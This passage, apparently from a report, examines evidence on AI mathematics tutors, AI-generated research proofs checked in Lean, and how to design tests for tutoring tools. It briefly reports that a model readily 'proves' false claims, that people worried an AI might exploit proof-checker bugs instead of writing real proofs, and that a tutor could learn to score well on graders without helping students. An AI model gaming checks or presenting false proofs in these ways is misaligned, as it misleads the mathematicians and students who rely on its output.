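The 0.14 SD figure covers Khan Academy and Khanmigo together, so it is not an estimate of the AI tutor's own effect. Khan acknowledges that students rarely used Khanmigo and says the organisation rebuilt its classroom product for this reason, making Khanmigo part of practice.

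### A university assistant that lowered grades

The University of Maryland considered giving its own AI assistant to all 40,000 students, and the provost asked for a trial first. In the autumn of 2025, a lottery assigned 15 of 30 professors to add the assistant to their classes, while the other 15 taught the same courses without it (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). The subjects included mathematics, English and biology.

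Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, report results for 2,379 students. Comparing sections of the same course, they found that access to the AI assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Activity on the university's online learning system fell by 0.90 SD. The estimated drop in grades was larger for students whose parents hadn't been to university.

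A fall of 0.37 SD is larger than the average gain from human tutoring, so it deserves some suspicion as well as attention. The grades came from different work set and marked by different professors, who knew whether their class had the assistant. The lottery also covered only 30 people, so a few strict markers in one group could have moved the result. Less online activity isn't necessarily bad, because students who can ask the assistant for an essay's due date have less reason to log in.

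But grades and activity fell together, which fits Liu and colleagues' suggestion that the assistant displaced things students were already doing to learn. The trial doesn't show whether this happened in mathematics, but it shows how access to an AI tutor could leave students worse off even if its answers are correct.

### Khanmigo, a teacher or a web search

Megan Ennion's *How can we… examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (2025) describes a trial of an AI tutor at Cambridge. About 150 students at a sixth-form college in England attempted up to eight mathematics questions that Ennion had chosen to be too hard for them. One group could ask a simplified version of Khanmigo for help, another could ask a human teacher, and the third could use the internet.

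The *British Journal of Educational Technology* published the results in 2026. Students worked in two 20-minute rounds, and both Khanmigo and the teacher gave hints but not answers, according to 东方财富网's *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), a Chinese news report. The web-search group had AI features switched off. Students with the teacher solved the most problems, and their ratings of question difficulty fell the most between rounds. After the second round, students with Khanmigo reported putting in significantly more effort than those with the teacher.

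Afterwards, 5.8% of the teacher group said they felt stressed, compared with 19.2% of the Khanmigo group and 32% of the web-search group. Each group had about 50 students, so the gap between the Khanmigo and teacher groups was about seven students. The three groups were about equally willing to take on hard problems in future.

Ennion thinks that Khanmigo helped students persist, while the teacher was better at noticing confusion and frustration and adjusting to them. The extra effort could also mean that Khanmigo left students with more of the work, which might be good or bad for learning. The trial, held at a single college, doesn't show which, because it measured students' attitudes and their performance with help but didn't test them later without it.

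### More favourable results

In May and June 2025, the education company Eedi and Google DeepMind tested LearnLM, Google's model for education, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in UK secondary schools. When a student's wrong answer on Eedi's mathematics platform revealed a misconception, the student was randomly assigned a pre-written hint, a text chat with a human tutor, or a chat in which LearnLM drafted the messages and a human tutor checked each one before sending it.

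Students who chatted with LearnLM corrected their mistake more than 90% of the time, compared with 65% for those who read a hint, according to Eedi. This is weak evidence of learning, since the students had just discussed the same question. Success rates on the next topic are more informative. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* gives them as 66% after a chat with LearnLM, 61% after a chat with a human tutor and 56% after a hint.

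The difference between LearnLM and the human tutors could be due to chance. A discussion on Eedi's blog gives 95% intervals of 61.1% to 71.2% for LearnLM and 55.8% to 65.4% for the human tutors. These intervals overlap, but that alone doesn't rule out a significant difference. If the two estimates are independent, the difference is about 5.5 points, with a standard error of about 3.6. That implies roughly a 94% chance that LearnLM did better, with a plausible range from slightly worse to 12 or 13 points better. It is safer to conclude that LearnLM was at least about as good as the human tutors than that it was better.

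Tutors read every message from LearnLM, so the result applies to a supervised AI. Students also thought they were chatting with a person, and KRDO's *AI tutors, with a little human help, offer 'reliable' instruction, study finds* notes that they didn't know whether AI was involved. They might have tried less hard if they had thought they were chatting with a machine. The study assigned students at random at each session, so the same student could get a hint on Monday and LearnLM on Thursday. This design compares immediate effects efficiently, but it can't show how a year with LearnLM affects exam results.

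Some of the most favourable results come from a trial in Sierra Leone that compared Guided Learning, a study mode in Google's Gemini, with ordinary lessons. Google researchers helped write the study. *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026) calls the gains in mathematics "huge" and reports that students and teachers used the tool actively. In Ghana, an experiment in 11 schools found that two sessions a week with Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp, produced a gain of about 0.36 standard deviations.

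These gains are much larger than Tennessee's, but both the tutors and the comparison groups differed. Oreopoulos and Low point out that practice software has had its largest effects where it replaced especially weak teaching. In Tennessee, most of the comparison classes already had practice software and the students worked in groups of four to eight. An AI tutor that looks excellent when it replaces weak teaching could easily look unnecessary in classes like Tennessee's.

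Schools in Deer Valley, Arizona, made Goblins, another AI mathematics tutor, available to 6,000 middle-school students in 2025–26. Students who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. But the study didn't use a lottery, so, as Barshay warns, the students who used Goblins more may simply have been more motivated and might have done as well without it.

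Goblins is more interesting for how many students used it. Half reached two problems a week, whereas a rule of thumb is that about 5% of students use educational software as its makers intend. Students could talk with a cartoon version of their teacher in English, Spanish and other languages, and real teachers chose the problems. But two problems a week is a modest target, and only 6% of students used Goblins for half an hour a week, a more common recommendation.

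### What the studies add up to

Pooling the results of many studies should give a steadier answer than any single trial if the underlying experiments are sound, but research on AI in education has a poor record with this method. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit of 39 papers that pooled earlier studies. All 39 found benefits, and the audit found serious flaws that peer review had missed.

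The most careful survey so far comes from SCALE, a research group at Stanford University. Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) updated the group's March review in its November 2026 edition. They used a language model to screen 868 new papers, and researchers read the 97 most promising. Thirty-two met their standard for evidence of cause and effect, which brought the total to 52.

Their main conclusion is that AI seems more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, although neither use helps consistently. Socratic tutors, adaptive practice and general chatbots all raised scores in some studies. Other studies found that AI tutors and on-demand hints were no better than ordinary materials or practice platforms. Students often enjoyed using AI even when they learned no more from it. Specially built educational tools didn't always do better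 than general chatbots.

The longest follow-ups that showed lasting gains took place three days to a week after the lessons, so the review doesn't show whether students remember more at the end of the year. Most of the new studies were done in universities, and more of them measured learning in science and computing than in mathematics. The review covers research through June 2026, before the Tennessee and Maryland papers came out.

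Deming, an economist, counted 75 studies, mostly randomised trials, and was more hopeful. He classed 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative. Three days earlier, Meltzer (2026) had summed up the SCALE review in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don't let the kids know*, writing that most AI tools don't help students learn.

The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Deming's collection also covers AI for writing and feedback, and a tally gives a short laboratory session the same weight as two years in 18 schools. To check whether researchers had withheld unfavourable results, he looked at the 14 studies whose plans had definitely been registered in advance. Nine of them (64%) were positive, almost the same share as in the whole collection. This is reassuring, but with only 14 studies the underlying share could be anywhere from about 40% to 85%.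 It is reasonable to conclude that AI can help students learn mathematics, but the evidence does not justify expecting that benefit in any particular school.

### Why the gains were small

An AI tutor can fail because its mathematics is wrong, because it teaches badly, because students don't use it, or because they rely on it too much. Improving its score on a mathematics benchmark would directly address only the first problem.

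When AI tutoring falls short, mathematical errors seem to be a small part of the reason. In the Eedi trial, human tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's messages with few or no changes. The remaining 23.6% is a rough upper limit on the share with serious errors. The real share is probably much lower, because a tutor may rewrite a message that is correct but unclear or badly timed. KRDO's report calls the results "near-flawless". Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (December 2026) describes AI teaching as fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition.

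The Tennessee figures suggest that perfect accuracy might change little. If, for illustration, 2% of a tutor's replies contained a mathematical error and students asked for help in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, one reply per conversation would put an error in 0.17 × 0.02, or about 0.3%, of those sessions. The median conversation in Tennessee had three student messages, and three replies would raise the figure to about 1%. Eliminating the tutor's errors would therefore improve at most about 1% of these sessions, while getting students to ask for help twice as often would affect another 17%.

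The calculation treats every session alike. An error that teaches a child a false rule could do more harm than one missed conversation, and errors would matter more if students used the tutor constantly. If every session included three replies and 2% of replies contained an error, about 6% of sessions would include at least one.

The quality of the teaching probably matters more. Ennion's students solved more problems with a teacher than with Khanmigo, even though both gave hints instead of answers. Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports on research in which an AI tool struggled to give high-quality feedback. These results fit the tutoring benchmarks, on which models that solve problems well often fail to adapt to the student. In the Eedi trial, however, supervised AI did about as well as human tutors or better.

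Low use was the clearest problem in Tennessee. Oreopoulos and Low attribute it less to the tutor than to students' reluctance to seek help, a familiar problem among struggling students. The trial can't really show whether students were unwilling to seek help or found the tutor unappealing. A student who wants an explanation and keeps getting questions might reasonably stop asking, and the wider use of Goblins suggests that design and teachers' involvement affect how much students use a tutor.

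Simple changes to the design may not be enough, though. In January 2026, Khan Academy set Khanmigo to open automatically shortly after the page loaded, but students in the trial messaged it no more than before. On a reading platform in US elementary schools, encouragement from human tutors increased children's use of the software but didn't improve their achievement. Two trials of Eedi's homework platform pointed to the importance of teachers. Teachers in the successful trial brought badly answered homework questions into the next day's lesson, while only a third of teachers in the unsuccessful trial used the platform in class at all.

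The opposite problem is that students rely on AI too much. Walker and colleagues describe a study that compared two kinds of problem on an adaptive mathematics platform: text problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, and graph problems, which were harder to enter. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time practising the text problems than the graph problems, and they also did worse on them, relative to the graph problems, in supervised tests. The study wasn't randomised, and nobody recorded who had used a chatbot, but it is hard to think of another reason why results for the two kinds of problem diverged.

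Restrictions can prevent some of this, as they did with the tutoring version of GPT-4 in Turkey. But AI tutors designed to withhold answers haven't consistently beaten learning without AI, according to The Hechinger Report. It also describes a team at the University of Pennsylvania that is using AI to choose what a student practises next instead of how to explain it. The Tennessee results give some support to this idea, since well-chosen practice probably produced most of the gain there.

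This evidence weakens the inference from benchmark scores to classroom readiness, specifically the step from solving problems to helping students learn. GPT-4 had already reached 92% on GSM8K when Khanmigo launched, and the students in Tennessee were working on remedial middle-school mathematics, so they were not held back by an AI that couldn't solve the problems.

### Newer models and longer trials

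Randomised trials are slow and AI models change quickly. The Maryland students used an assistant from 2025, and the Tennessee trial ended before Khan Academy's full redesign reached its schools. We can't tell directly from these results what GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 would do in the same classrooms.

It isn't obvious that newer models would do better. They should make fewer mathematical errors, but there was little to gain there. If they are also better at working out what a student has misunderstood, and can do it by talking with the student while looking at the student's page, they could improve both the teaching and students' willingness to use it. But a model that solves everything instantly is more tempting to a student who wants to finish the homework, and it gives that student fewer reasons to check the answer. A trial of an old model is weak evidence about a new model's explanations,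 but it may be better evidence about students' behavior, because they will probably keep avoiding effort whichever model they have.

The trials also provide little evidence about children using ordinary chatbots at home, with no scheduled session and no teacher present. Average effects can hide worse results for some students. Liu and colleagues found larger losses among first-generation students, while Oreopoulos and Low found no clear differences between groups but couldn't rule out moderate ones.

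Some better evidence is coming. Tennessee's state test will provide a check independent of MAP, whose scores Khan Academy also used to choose each student's exercises. A larger successor to the Eedi trial, registered as *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, will run in more UK classrooms. Meanwhile, a school trying a new tutor could choose by lottery which classes get it first, then give every class the same test, without AI, at the end of term.

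## Real-world readiness: mathematical work outside school

An AI tutor succeeds only if its students can later do the mathematics without it. Engineers and research mathematicians can keep using AI, so they care more about whether its answers are correct and useful. A research problem is often a precise statement to prove or disprove, but in applied work, deciding what to calculate can be a large part of the job.

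### Open problems that AI has solved

In research mathematics, the results of 2026 are strong evidence against the idea that high scores overstate what AI can do. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. An AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The hypothesis states that all the zeros of the zeta function within a certain vertical strip lie on the strip's centre line. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how the mathematician Alpöge published the proof in Lean and others rushed to check it.

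Nobody had published a solution to either problem, so the models can't have memorised one. Near-perfect scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier were indeed a sign that AI could do research mathematics.

People outside the AI companies have seen the same ability. Goldberg (2026), an Oxford computer scientist, writes in *Mathematics and AI* of not believing AI had this ability until late July. By September, AI could solve some difficult problems from a single prompt, including a few that Goldberg had tried and failed to solve.

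In August, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers still doubted that AI was better than people at every aspect of mathematics. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) reasoned that AI is so fast that if it were better, it would already have produced a flood of results, which did come two months later.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number of problems tried at about 4,000, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved (about 234, or 6% of the problems tried) and another 27%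 as solved in special cases.

These rates are lower than GPT-6 Astra's 98% on FrontierMath's tier 4, but the problems were on the list because mathematicians had failed to solve them. Leech and colleagues also note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%. Such a rate depends heavily on which problems the company picks, so it is weak evidence of how the model would do on a problem that someone else brings to it.

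The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues value very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost the same, each problem with progress cost about 11 times as much, or $1,100 to $11,000, which is still cheap for a problem that has occupied specialists for years.

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Other results have similar dependencies. A 62-page paper on determining which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote.

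Four days after the release, 14 more proofs had needed repairs, which is normal in new mathematical research. The known faults affected about 2% of the papers, which is a minimum because hardly anyone had had time to read them.

A user would also want to know what the model did with the other 3,600 or so problems. Reporting that it had found no proof would do little harm, but an expert could spend weeks finding the mistake in a convincing false proof. The successes don't show how often each happened, and false proofs are a concern because GPT-5.4 readily "proves" false research claims.

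### What a machine-checked proof adds

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, reports that about 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code. None of the three withdrawn papers did. Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) explains that in a formal proof, software checks every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel makes the final check. However an AI writes the proof, the kernel accepts it only if each step follows from the rules.

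A machine-checked proof is evidence about the answer the user has received, not about the model's record on other problems, so the user can skip most of the inferences needed to get from a benchmark score to a decision. If a program can discard a model's failures, the model is valuable even when it succeeds only 9% of the time. A model that succeeds 98% of the time may still be dangerous if nobody can tell which answers are wrong.

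However, the kernel can't check whether the code states the intended theorem. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A short Lean version that looks right at first glance is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of that version would pass.

A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the code also required c to be smaller than a, the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

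Xena found that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code in these cases covered the main theorem. Still, a reader who took "comes with Lean code" to mean that a computer had checked the main theorem would have been wrong about one time in eight.

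The kernel can have bugs. Breitner describes a short spike in bug discoveries in 2026, when AI became good at finding them, and some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had seen no AI do this without being asked. Lean's developers recommend running several independent checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. For the Riemann hypothesis, people also used Breitner's new checker, which comes with a formal proof of correctness.

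### The cost of checking

Formal proof used to take far too much work for most research. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) starts from an old rule of thumb that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, OpenAI's 166-page paper on the equations of fluid flow would have needed 166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours of human work. OpenAI verified it in 17 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the comparison sets a person's working hours against elapsed time on possibly many computers. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, the work would still have taken people more than 13,000 hours.

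*Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) reports that mathematicians can now formalize their own papers in Lean with a subscription to a frontier model. Very large proofs still need powerful computers. When Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem, Xena's reviewer ran out of computer memory and needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of RAM.

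As checking proofs takes less effort, more of the remaining work is checking statements. This can be easy, as with one paper in OpenAI's release that proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses a definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard library. It is much harder for the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The AI company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification, but the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions.

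*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. This could happen if, for example, later proofs build on definitions that nobody has read.

Proofs not written in formal code still need experts to check them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of ten research problems, acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Even a formally checked result can be hard to read. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, on the paper proving it. Lean had accepted a proof, but Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help. GPT-6 Astra pieced together the claims Moshkovitz needed from different parts of the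 paper.

### Whether solving problems is the point

Many mathematicians object to measuring success by solved problems. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists accept that AI can solve major open problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

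The declaration's argument resembles the case against relying on benchmark scores. Solving a famous problem used to require new insight, so a solution was a sure sign of it. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. If AI produces solutions faster than people can absorb them, the number of solved problems no longer indicates how much anyone understands. The declaration also raises questions about credit and warns that AI's ideas will never become "fully alive" unless mathematicians take them up.

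Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, agreed with much of this but declined to sign. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), Gowers argues that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems, and that the declaration comes close to calling the second group wrong. Gowers discloses having free, early access to OpenAI's models but receiving no payment from the company.

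The blog Proofs and Prompts published two more replies in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, of Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully understood, and regards machine-checked proofs as another tool. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most but notes that universities have long rewarded people for producing papers. Doğan argues that it would be odd to blame machines for becoming efficient at what the profession rewards.

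Nguyen's reply is convincing for someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true, but it doesn't help someone who wants a new method. On that point, the declaration's worry fits the early evidence. The day after OpenAI's release, Aaronson reported that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. According to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". People may come to understand the proofs as they study the papers, or as AI gets better at explaining them. The objection shows that a buyer can't assume people will understand AI's solutions, but it doesn't show that benchmark scores overstate AI's ability to solve problems.

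### Formulating a problem and calculating the answer

A great theorem may also have no immediate use. One of OpenAI's papers gives a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which is used throughout engineering to split signals into frequencies. The fastest method known before took time proportional to n log n for n data points. The new one replaces log n with log n to the power of roughly 0.9999999999999. For a billion data points, log n is about 30 (in base 2), so the new method reduces the work by less than a trillionth, even ignoring any extra overhead. Aaronson knew of no direct practical uses for any of the results, but expected some to follow once people understand the ideas.

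Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding and usefulness can't be separated, because people who lack the relevant understanding can't work out what they need to ask.

A workshop has 120 hours a week to make tables and chairs. A table takes 3 hours and earns £90, and a chair takes 2 hours and earns £40. With x tables and y chairs, the task is to maximise 90x + 40y while keeping 3x + 2y at or below 120. The best plan is 40 tables and no chairs, which earns £3,600. No plan can earn more, because 90x + 40y is never more than 30 × (3x + 2y), which is at most 30 × 120 = 3,600.

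But suppose customers buy a table only with four chairs, a fact the owner thought too obvious to mention. Then y must be at least 4x, and the best plan is 10 tables and 45 chairs, for £2,700. The first plan was correct for the problem as written, and came with a proof, but it would have left the workshop with 40 tables it couldn't sell.

Leaving out the condition is the same kind of error as writing a Lean statement that doesn't match its theorem. A mathematician can catch the mismatch by comparing the code with the published conjecture, but the workshop has no written version of the condition, which only the owner knows.

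The modelling-contest results only partly support this. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on well-defined problems than on open-ended ones, but older models in another test were better at formulating problems than at coding and analysing results. In those tests, the contest organisers had already described the situation and supplied the data, whereas someone in a workplace may first have to find out that a condition exists.

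Even pure mathematics involves much work besides proving things. The blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimates a productivity gain of about 50% from AI, although AI often does in minutes what used to take hours. If the steps that AI speeds up now take almost no time, a 50% gain means that they used to take only about a third of the working time. The remaining work includes thinking of theorems worth proving and reorganising the results to make them clear. This is one person's impression, but it shows how speeding up some steps enormously can produce only a modest gain overall.

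The UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences expects people to remain essential for choosing questions, judging whether AI's results are reliable and applying them, according to the summary that Tao (2026) quotes in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*. This forecast comes from an organisation of mathematicians, who have an obvious interest in it. Forecasts about what AI will leave to people have not held up well in this field. Gowers's doubts from August, for example, lasted about two months.

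### When a high score carries over

A high score is most useful when the problem is well posed, checking is cheap and the user can judge the result. Suppose a model is right with probability p, an unnoticed error costs D, and a check costs c and catches a share d of the errors. Checking is worthwhile if

c < d × (1 − p) × D

The same model, with the same score, can be a good investment or a gamble depending on how well its user catches errors. If a model is right 98% of the time on a firm's own problems and an unnoticed error costs £10,000, errors cost an average of £200 per answer without checking. An expert who spends an hour checking each answer, at £80, and catches nine errors in ten saves an average of £180. Someone who spends the same hour but catches only one in four saves £50, which is less than the check costs, and leaves most of the risk in place.

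For a theorem with a short, familiar statement, Lean makes c small and d almost 1, so even a model that usually fails can be useful. For an applied problem, redoing the calculation catches arithmetic errors but not mistakes in the formulation. The user must also estimate p from problems like their own rather than from a score on GSM8K or FrontierMath.

An engineer sizing a beam needs all three conditions. The beam must be strong enough for the largest bending moment. If it rests on a support at each end and carries an even load, that moment is wL²/8, where w is the load per metre and L is the length. With 5 kilonewtons per metre over 6 metres, it is 22.5 kilonewton-metres. Any current frontier model should get this right, and the engineer can check it in a minute. But if the floor above will hold a library and the load is really 8 kilonewtons per metre, the correct answer is 36 kilonewton-metres,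 which is 60% higher. A structural engineer would ask what the floor is for, but a homeowner might not know that it matters.

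## Designing tests that stay informative

A test of a homework tutor for 12-year-olds should include questions with missing details, because children that age leave details out without knowing that they matter. People who design a general benchmark can't plan for such omissions, because they don't know who will use the model or what for.

### A test for a homework tutor

Suppose a group of schools wants to choose an AI mathematics tutor for 12-year-olds to use at home, with no adult reading the replies. The schools could use a five-part test based on weaknesses that researchers have found in AI models.

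| Part | Example | Good response | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard problems | A recipe for 4 people needs 300 g of flour. How much do 10 people need? | 750 g | Program |
| Altered versions | The recipe is for 6 people and needs 420 g, and the flour costs £1.20 a bag | 700 g | Program |
| Real-world judgement | 100 pupils travel in minibuses that hold 16. How many minibuses do they need? | 7 | Program, or a teacher if several answers are sensible |
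| Flawed questions | A rectangle has a perimeter of 20 cm. What is its area? | Points out that a side length is missing | Two trained raters |
| Student work | A student writes that 0.35 is bigger than 0.4 | Recognises that the student compared 35 with 4, and gives a hint | Two mathematics teachers |

Each real-world or flawed item needs a matching item without the catch. A tutor that rounds up every remainder gets the minibus question right, but it fails when asked how many 16 kg sacks 100 kg of rice will fill completely (6). If the rectangle question also gives a width of 4 cm, the area is 24 cm², and a tutor that still asks for more information has wrongly treated the question as flawed. The car-wash experiments paired questions in the same way.

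Many tutors won't tell a child the final answer, which makes the first two parts awkward to run. Testers can instead pose as a student, submit one right answer and one wrong one, and record whether the tutor accepts each. Before the test is used, two people should also solve every item independently, because mistakes in the answer key matter most when tutors score near the top.

### Checking the graders

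Raters can sort replies to flawed questions by whether they point out the flaw, silently repair it or answer as if nothing were wrong. Teachers grading the replies to student work judge whether the tutor correctly identified the student's misconception and whether it left the student something to do. Two people grade each reply without knowing which product it came from, and a third settles disagreements.

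If most replies are good, two graders will often agree by luck. The usual measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two teachers each pass 80% of the replies and agree on 90% of them. If they had passed replies at random at that rate, they would have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. If each had passed only half the replies, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. Low agreement often means the graders read the criteria differently, in which case the test's makers should rewrite the criteria before comparing products.

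Human grading is expensive, and whether it is practical depends on how often the test is run. If two teachers each grade the same 100 replies from one product, at three minutes a reply, they need ten hours in total. A group of schools comparing five tutors once could probably manage the 50 hours required. A developer that tests a new version every week would probably want an AI grader.

Teachers can estimate an AI grader's error by regrading a random sample of replies. Suppose the AI grader passes 80% of 1,000 replies. In a random sample of 200, it passes 82% and teachers pass 73%, so its pass rate is about 9 points too high, and a better estimate for the whole set is 71%. Each product needs its own correction, since an AI grader may favour replies written in its own style. If the AI grader and the teachers often disagree in both directions, the correction becomes so noisy that the AI grades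 add little to the teachers' sample.

### Why the scores should stay separate

Model A gets 98% of standard problems right and handles 60% of flawed questions well, while Model B gets 95% and 90%. A leads by three points on a test of standard problems alone. If 20% of the items are flawed, B leads by 3.6 points, because A scores 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 60 = 90.4% and B scores 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 90 = 94.0%.

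If a share f of the items is flawed, A scores 98 − 38f and B scores 95 − 5f. The two scores are equal when f is 1/11, or about 9%, so whoever sets the share of flawed items determines whether A or B ranks higher, perhaps without realising it.

The mix of questions should match what children send, which schools can learn from a sample of real chats. Schools also have to decide how much each kind of error matters. If teachers think answering a flawed question as if it were sound does three times as much harm as an ordinary wrong answer, B becomes the better choice once flawed questions exceed about 3% of the total.

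Separate scores let each school apply its own weights. Schools can also set a minimum for each score, so that a tutor's excellent arithmetic can't make up for handling flawed questions badly.

### Error bars, replacement and retirement

To keep a benchmark useful, Akhtar and colleagues recommend that its makers include enough items, or hard enough ones, for the differences between models to exceed the noise, and that they refresh the items regularly. They also recommend that leaderboards show confidence intervals and that makers decide in advance when to revise or retire the test.

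The error bars show how many items each part needs. With 50 flawed questions, the 30-point gap between A and B is nearly four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The three-point gap on standard problems would need about 290 items just to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. A small test could therefore detect the difference that matters most to children, even if it left the order on a standard leaderboard uncertain.

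Adding similar items improves precision slowly, because halving the error bars takes four times as many items. Harder items can separate strong models more efficiently, but in a test for 12-year-olds the difficulty should come from subtler misconceptions rather than more advanced mathematics.

Akhtar and colleagues suggest rotating hidden sets of test items and collecting new items that current models get wrong. Their evidence that this delays saturation is thin. They make a general observation about benchmarks that have lasted and give three examples, but they had left one of these, BIG-Bench, out of their statistics because its results were out of date. Still, new items guard against memorisation.

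The schools could replace a third of the items each year and keep the rest to link one year's scores to the next. If every tutor does worse on the new items, the new items are probably harder. If only one tutor does worse, its developer may have trained it on the old items. Items chosen because current models fail them need a separate score, since choosing them that way makes them unrepresentative of what children ask.

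A new test will saturate too, as FrontierMath's hardest tier did, but schools can keep using it. Once the best AI tutors' scores on standard problems differ by less than the margin of error, schools can stop using those problems to rank tutors and keep them as a minimum requirement. Schools could still use them to detect an update that made a tutor worse.

### When developers train for the test

Developers will train their tutors on any test that influences sales. This can improve a tutor if learning to ask for a missing side length teaches it to notice missing information in general. But it might instead learn that short questions about rectangles are usually flawed. The twins would expose that shortcut, and so would new items in unfamiliar settings.

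Tests that score replies to student work are harder to protect, because an AI tutor can learn to earn high scores without helping students, much as the model trained on the lesson-plan index did. Teachers who read whole conversations are more likely to notice this than a program that scores each reply separately. That is one reason to keep some human grading even when an AI grader agrees well with people.

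### Giving up the old format

In May 2026, Epoch AI declared the usual recipe for reasoning benchmarks obsolete. The recipe calls for text-only tasks with easily graded answers that human experts can complete within several hours and still do better than AI. Epoch AI proposes giving up at least one of these four features:

- **Text only.** Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked AI models to find the step in the manual that first used each part. The best models scored around 40%. People seemed to need less than half an hour, although there was no proper human baseline.
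- **Short tasks.** A model could play a long series of card games, which would show whether it improves with experience as people do.
- **Easy grading.** At the 2025 IMO, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as students' solutions. Epoch AI suggests using other systems in which people already judge each other's work, such as best-paper awards and law reviews.
- **Human superiority.** Benchmarks can use unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check, or tasks with no obvious maximum, such as making a program run faster.

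The first three changes suit tests of the homework tutor. Testers could photograph real exercise books, follow a tutor through a month of sessions to see whether it remembers what a child found difficult, and ask the people who observe teachers' lessons to read the transcripts. The fourth change doesn't suit these tests, because homework doesn't require mathematics that no person can do.

All of this takes more time and money, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The essay also defends narrower tests of reasoning, because when AI fails at a realistic task, people still need to find out why. If students learn nothing from an AI tutor, it may have misread their handwriting, misdiagnosed their mistakes or given away the solutions. Separate scores for each of these would help the tutor's developer find the cause.

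### Reviving old benchmarks with AI judges

A cheaper idea is to keep the old problems and grade the answers more finely. Two models may give the same answer to a problem, but one may explain the steps better. In *SEAL*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried finer grading on GSM8K and three other benchmarks, using eight models with nearly tied scores on each.

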